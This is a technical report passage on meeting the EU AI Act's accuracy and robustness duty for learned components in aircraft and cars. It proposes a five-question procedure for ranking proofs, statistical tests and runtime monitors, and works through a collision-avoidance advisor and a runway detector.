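Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, make the system resilient to errors and faults, and take measures against adversarial inputs where appropriate. The Act sets no numerical thresholds and does not require a formal guarantee, so how providers show compliance depends largely on the technical standards that European bodies are still writing.

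The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aircraft and cars come under the Act only indirectly, through their own safety laws. For aviation, Article 108 requires future rules to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet the robustness duty by following EASA's specifications, including their limit on how critical a learned component may be.

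## How to rank the mechanisms for a high-assurance certificate

Certification rules list objectives and the evidence that could meet them, but they don't specify which guarantee an applicant should pursue first. Several published schemes for choosing evidence use different criteria to judge which evidence is better.

### How published schemes choose evidence

The NASA report by Agogino and colleagues groups the evidence under six topics: operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. The list works as a checklist but doesn't rank the topics. An applicant whose only evidence is a verifier's proof can use it to see that the data and the architecture still need support.

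*AI Assessment in Practice* describes a certification scheme that a Swiss team, Forster, Schilling and colleagues, is developing with the company CertX. The team analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and identified 95 technical methods for assessing AI systems. They chose 50 for testing, based on relevance, execution time, reliance on available information and the amount of computation required. They tried the workflow on a classifier of skin lesions and a detector of vehicles on construction sites. These criteria suit a certifier who must assess many products at reasonable expense. They are less suitable for a high-assurance certificate, because three of the four concern how easy a method is to run, and the paper doesn't explain how much weight relevance has relative to the others.

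In *A Maturity Model for Data Trusts*, Stewing and Howar rank evidence and put formal methods at the top. A data trust is a network that shares data under agreed conditions. Their ranking depends on who or what ensures that the trust follows the rules: the individual programmer at level 1, the organisation with its code reviews at level 2, the technical platform at level 3, and a proof at level 4. One such rule is that the system must log every operation on the data. At level 4, the logging function issues a receipt, and the compiler rejects any program that tries to perform an operation without one. Their example in the programming language Rust proves that every operation has a log entry. It doesn't prove that every log entry has a matching operation, because Rust lets a program discard an unused receipt.

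This order works for data trusts because the rule is exact and the regulation already requires it. With a learned component, however, a developer could reach the top level by proving that a runway detector tolerates a one-step change in brightness, even though that proof would do little to protect passengers.

Two other schemes avoid this problem by starting from the harm. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Their example is a car's camera that looks for stop signs. Safety engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver. From this they derive requirements for the detector:

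- It detects a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's path.
- It reports a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

In AMLAS, evidence matters only for the safety claim it supports. An applicant who relies on a proof must also show that the proved property captures the intent of the requirement and that the formal model represents the network and its surroundings. For test results, the applicant must show that the test data are sufficient and that the test platform resembles the real one.

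In the first stage of Levy and Perl's scheme, a public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability δ and the range of disturbances that the component must withstand. In the second, a statistical test calculates an upper limit on the failure rate, and the component passes only if this limit is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some accidents will still happen. Separating these stages is sensible whichever test the authority uses, because it stops developers from choosing their own pass mark.

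Their worked example, an emergency braking system, contains no measured failure rate, and its units don't match. The limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, but their tool RoMA estimates the chance of failure per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a wrong output on a single image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

### Proof, statistics or architecture first

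Behind these schemes lies a disagreement about which evidence should carry the main safety claim.

The main argument for proof is that no practical test programme can show a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. A deterministic guarantee also covers inputs that nobody thought to test, including an attacker's, as long as they lie inside the proved region. Even a failed proof attempt can be useful if it produces a counterexample, which gives engineers a specific fault to correct.

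Bensalem and colleagues reply that deterministic guarantees are infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. They contrast a "binary" view of safety, in which engineers find the exact boundary within which a system is safe, with a "probabilistic" view, in which they measure how likely each outcome is. They think the binary view may hold mainly for traditional systems with simple, predictable behaviour. They are probably right about camera networks, but their claim goes too far for a network like ACAS Xu, which has so few inputs that a program can search whole encounters.

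Statistical tests can measure what people care about, such as whether a detector found the runway, without a formula that defines a runway in pixels. They also produce a number that an authority can compare with its limit. Levy and Perl add that anyone can repeat a test against the same limit, and that a software update requires only new samples. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) links such numbers to the rest of the system by breaking a quantitative safety requirement down into requirements for the learned component, then assessing the component with reliability models. However, the samples have to resemble the conditions the component will meet in service, and the number needed becomes impractical somewhere between failure targets of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹.

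Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, would rather not rely on the network at all. Classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want to minimise trust in the learned part and guard it with simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured. Their position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), calls this the "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI", and treats learned components as untrusted black boxes. A large practical benefit is that the safety argument still holds when developers retrain the network.

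But a guard needs enough information about the world to detect danger. Suppose a camera network places the runway 40 metres too far to the left. A guard that compares the aircraft's path with the network's own estimate will detect no error, so it needs a separate source, such as satellite navigation. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard itself may have to use it. The guard then needs assurance too, and it may fail on the same images. The system also needs a safe fallback. And a guard can be too strict. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a monitor that warns about every input makes a network safe but useless.

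None of the three positions is right for every component. Proof requires a property that can be formally specified, statistical evidence requires a target that testing can feasibly confirm, and a guard must be able to detect the danger independently of the component it protects against.

### A ranking procedure

The procedure below is this report's own synthesis, and no regulator has adopted it. The applicant starts with one hazard, lists the mechanisms that might help, and asks these five questions about each, in order.

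1. Does the property trace to a hazard? Engineers should be able to explain step by step how a violation could hurt someone. This is hardest for perception. As Agogino and colleagues observe, the training data there stand in for detailed requirements, and the usual performance metrics don't readily relate to safety objectives.
2. Do the covered inputs match the operating domain? A proof about the neighbourhoods of 1,000 test points covers only those neighbourhoods, and tests flown in summer don't cover snow.
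3. Can anyone check the assumptions in service? An aircraft can easily check that its own speed lies within the range that a proof assumes. It is much harder to confirm that this year's encounters follow the same distribution as the test set.
4. Does the strength reach the target? The two must be in the same units, whether per hour, per approach or per image, and a probabilistic guarantee needs its confidence level as well.
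5. Does the result hold for the deployed code, with its rounding, its conversion and its actual processor?

A mechanism that passes all five questions can support the main safety claim. The applicant ranks the others by the first question each one fails, with a later failure ranking higher. If two mechanisms first fail at the same question, the one with the smaller gap ranks higher. The applicant compares cost and tool readiness only if they are still tied.

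The order reflects how hard each gap is to repair. Engineers can often close a gap in the deployed code by bounding the rounding errors. They can strengthen a guarantee with more tests or a redundant component. A monitor can check some assumptions, and an operator can agree to fly only in the conditions that the evidence covers, though it may lose a lot of business by doing so. But if the property is unrelated to the hazard, engineers have to start again with another property. A low-ranked mechanism may still help find faults during development.

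Giving each mechanism points on every criterion and adding them up would be simpler. The table does this for a runway detector, with invented scores from 0 to 10. It compares a proof that tiny pixel changes don't alter the detector's output with a test on real approaches.

| Criterion | Proof for tiny pixel changes | Test on real approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the hazard | 0 | 9 |
| Inputs covered | 2 | 7 |
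| Assumptions checkable in service | 9 | 5 |
| Strength | 10 | 4 |
| Holds for deployed code | 8 | 10 |
| Low cost and ready tools | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 38 | 37 |

The proof wins because it is cheap, although it has no bearing on whether the detector finds the runway in fog. Without the cost row, the test would win by 35 to 29. A heavier weight on relevance would correct this example, but the assessor would have to defend that weight, and high scores in some of the other rows could still make up for low scores in others. Excellent tools, for instance, could offset a failure rate far above the target. In the ordered procedure, the proof fails the first question, so the assessor never considers its cost.

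The same thing can happen within a single metric. Paterson and colleagues translate their three stop-sign requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which they describe as a weighted assessment of all three. A detector that misses signs might still reach 0.90 by raising fewer false alarms. They therefore ask the developer to show that meeting the threshold satisfies each of the original requirements, and they warn that a single value can rarely define safe performance.

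### Two components compared

The first component is a collision-avoidance advisor like the ACAS Xu networks. It takes five measurements as input, and the hazard is a mid-air collision. We assume that no other equipment checks it, so its target is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The second is a camera-based runway detector like the one described by Durand and colleagues. The hazard is that the aircraft follows a wrong position estimate close to the ground. Other equipment checks the result, so the target is 10⁻⁴ per approach.

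The table applies the five questions to a proof and a test for each component. The advisor's proof covers whole encounters, and the detector's proof covers every image that a trained generator can produce from a given aircraft position.

| Question | Advisor, proof | Advisor, tests | Detector, proof | Detector, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces to the hazard? | Yes, the aircraft stay apart | Yes, collisions per encounter | Yes, the position error stays small | Yes, wrong positions per approach |
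| Inputs match the domain? | Yes, if the search includes all speeds and directions | Yes, in a simulator | No, real images may differ from generated ones | Yes, if the sample includes every kind of runway and weather |
| Assumptions checkable? | Mostly, such as speeds and response times | No, too few real encounters to confirm the simulated mix | Hardly | Partly, by monitoring the inputs |
| Reaches the target? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, after about 30,000 independent clean approaches |
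| Holds for deployed code? | Yes, if the system rounds its inputs to a grid | Yes, on the flight computer | Only with an analysis of rounding | Yes, on the flight computer |

The advisor's proof has to cover whole encounters. Proofs about single advisories fail the first question, since they didn't rule out the collisions that Bak and Tran found. Bak and Tran's proof covers only part of the speed range, so an applicant would have to extend it considerably. Their rounding step also helps with the last question. It puts the inputs on a grid, so engineers can run the deployed code itself on every grid cell, which removes any difference between the verifier's arithmetic and the aircraft's.

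The next table ranks all the mechanisms, first for ordinary failures and then for an attacker who can choose the inputs. A dash means the mechanism on its own gives no bound against an attacker.

| Mechanism | Advisor | Advisor, attacker | Detector | Detector, attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over input regions | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Conventional monitor with a backup | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampled tests | 3 | – | 2 | – |
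| Conformal prediction | 4 | – | 3 | – |
| Added noise or a Lipschitz bound | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Generalisation bounds | 6 | – | 6 | – |

For the advisor, a monitor can pass all five questions as well, so whichever takes less work ranks higher. Working out the monitor's safe states takes the same kind of calculation over whole encounters as the proof, and the designers also have to build the backup and the switch, so the proof ranks narrowly first. An applicant who needs level A may have to put the monitor first, since EASA won't initially accept learned components at that level. Sampled tests and conformal prediction both fail the third question. Conformal prediction ranks lower because it also treats successive advisories as exchangeable, which they aren't within one encounter.

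For the detector, the monitor ranks first if the aircraft has another way to determine its position. It can compare the camera's estimate with satellite navigation and trigger a climb when they disagree. Sampled tests can also pass all five questions, but 30,000 independent, labelled approaches cost far more than a comparison with equipment already on board. Conformal prediction needs even more data and doesn't cover runways that the detector misses. Proofs drop from first place to fourth because they rely on generated images, which may leave out what matters in real ones.

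Added noise and Lipschitz bounds rank low for both components when the failures are ordinary, because faint noise seldom makes a detector miss a runway. Generalisation bounds rank last because those calculated for aviation systems limit an average training loss or score error, which cannot be traced to a particular hazard.

An attacker adds hazards and removes none, so the applicant needs both rankings. The mechanisms based on average behaviour drop out at the first question, because attackers don't follow natural frequencies. Robustness certificates rise, because faint tampering with a picture is now a hazard in its own right and they protect against it within a certified radius. Added noise ranks above the verifiers because it works on full-sized photographs. Both methods still fail at the second question, since an attacker could paint a bright patch beside the runway and change many pixels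 by far more than any certified radius allows.

The top-ranked mechanisms stay at the top, but their guarantees are weaker. Since some hostile intruders can always force a collision, the strongest realistic guarantee is that the system never turns an encounter it could escape into one it can't. The detector's monitor depends on the reliability of its second source. An attacker who can both fake satellite signals and alter the picture could make the two agree on the wrong position, so the designers should choose a source that the same attacker is unlikely to be able to tamper with.

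### Combining guarantees

A safety case normally uses several of these mechanisms. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) advocates making each step of the argument deductive, so that the conclusion follows from the claims beneath it, even though this can require more evidence. Suppose engineers prove that an aircraft touches down on the runway if the position estimate at a certain height is within 12 metres, and then use conformal prediction to show that the estimate is within 12 metres with 99% probability. They can't yet conclude that 99% of landings end on the runway, because the 99% applies only if the landings resemble the calibration set. In a deductive argument, the applicant must state that resemblance as a separate claim and support it, for example with a monitor that compares the camera's inputs with the calibration data.

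Deduction also determines how to handle conflicting evidence. If a test fails at a point inside a proved region, the verifier, an assumption or the deployed code is wrong. The applicant must find out which, and no number of successful tests elsewhere can outweigh the failure.

Applicants may add failure probabilities freely. If an argument needs several statements to be true, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their separate chances, however the statements are related. Two bounds that each have 95% confidence hold together with at least 90% confidence. Levy and Perl use a sum of this kind to divide a total risk among different conditions:

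P(failure) ≈ Σᵢ ωᵢ P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ,

where ωᵢ is how often condition εᵢ occurs. For the braking camera the conditions are glare, a scratched lens and thermal noise. The sum is a safe limit only if the list of conditions is complete and each failure probability includes the cases where conditions overlap. Glare on a scratched lens may be much worse than either alone, and engineers who simulate one condition at a time will never see it.

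Multiplication is different. For two components A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

The second factor equals B's ordinary failure rate only if a failure of A makes a failure of B no more likely. Suppose two runway detectors from different suppliers each fail on 10% of foggy approaches and never in clear air. If 1% of approaches are foggy, each detector has an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if their errors in fog are independent, both fail on 1% of foggy approaches, so the joint failure rate is 1 in 10,000 approaches. That is a hundred times higher than the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall rates. Without an argument about dependence, an applicant can claim only that the joint rate is no higher than the lower of the two rates. Here that is 1 in 1,000, the same as for one detector alone, so the applicant gets no credit for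 the second.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov say in *Mitigating potential deviations* that the correlation between failures is the key factor in how much a diverse second component helps. They cite the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

The same problem can arise with a single component that gets several chances. The stop-sign detector may miss 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss five frames in a row about 3 times in 10 million. But if they happen because a branch hides the sign, it will miss all five frames, and the chance stays close to 5%.

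Bensalem and colleagues draw a practical rule from this for proofs about whole systems. A single error rate for the network is enough if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere, but engineers who expect a correlation need a guarantee for the particular input. In the fog example, separate rates for fog and clear air would have given the right answer.

Agogino and colleagues describe a way to use test results inside a proof. Engineers replace a large network with a table of its measured error rates in a model of the system. A model checker, a program that explores everything a model can do, then calculates whether the system meets its requirement. Agogino and colleagues ask for further evidence that the test data represent actual operation. An assessor should also check whether the model draws a new error for each successive image, because doing so assumes, without argument,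 that the errors are independent.

In one situation an applicant can justify multiplying without measuring joint failures. Bensalem and colleagues cite the idea of "possible perfection", which Littlewood and Rushby applied in 2012 to systems with two channels. A simple monitor may contain no relevant fault at all. Let p be the network's failure rate and q the probability that the monitor contains any such fault. The system can fail only if the network fails and the monitor is faulty. Engineers settled whether the monitor is faulty when they finished building it, so the answer doesn't depend on which input arrives. For given values of p and q, the system's failure rate is therefore at most

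p × q.

If the network fails on 1 approach in 10,000 and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the probability that both fail is at most 10⁻⁷ per approach. The applicant adds a separate term for failures of the monitor's sensors. The two probability estimates must not depend on the same doubtful assumption, such as a misreading of the requirements that affected both designs.

This argument needs a component simple enough for a credible claim that it has no faults. It therefore doesn't work for two networks, since Bensalem and colleagues think it unlikely that any network for a real task is perfect, given how easily people find failures. With a simple monitor, tests can support p and a proof of the monitor's code can support a small q, but the architecture has to give the monitor its own way to detect the danger.
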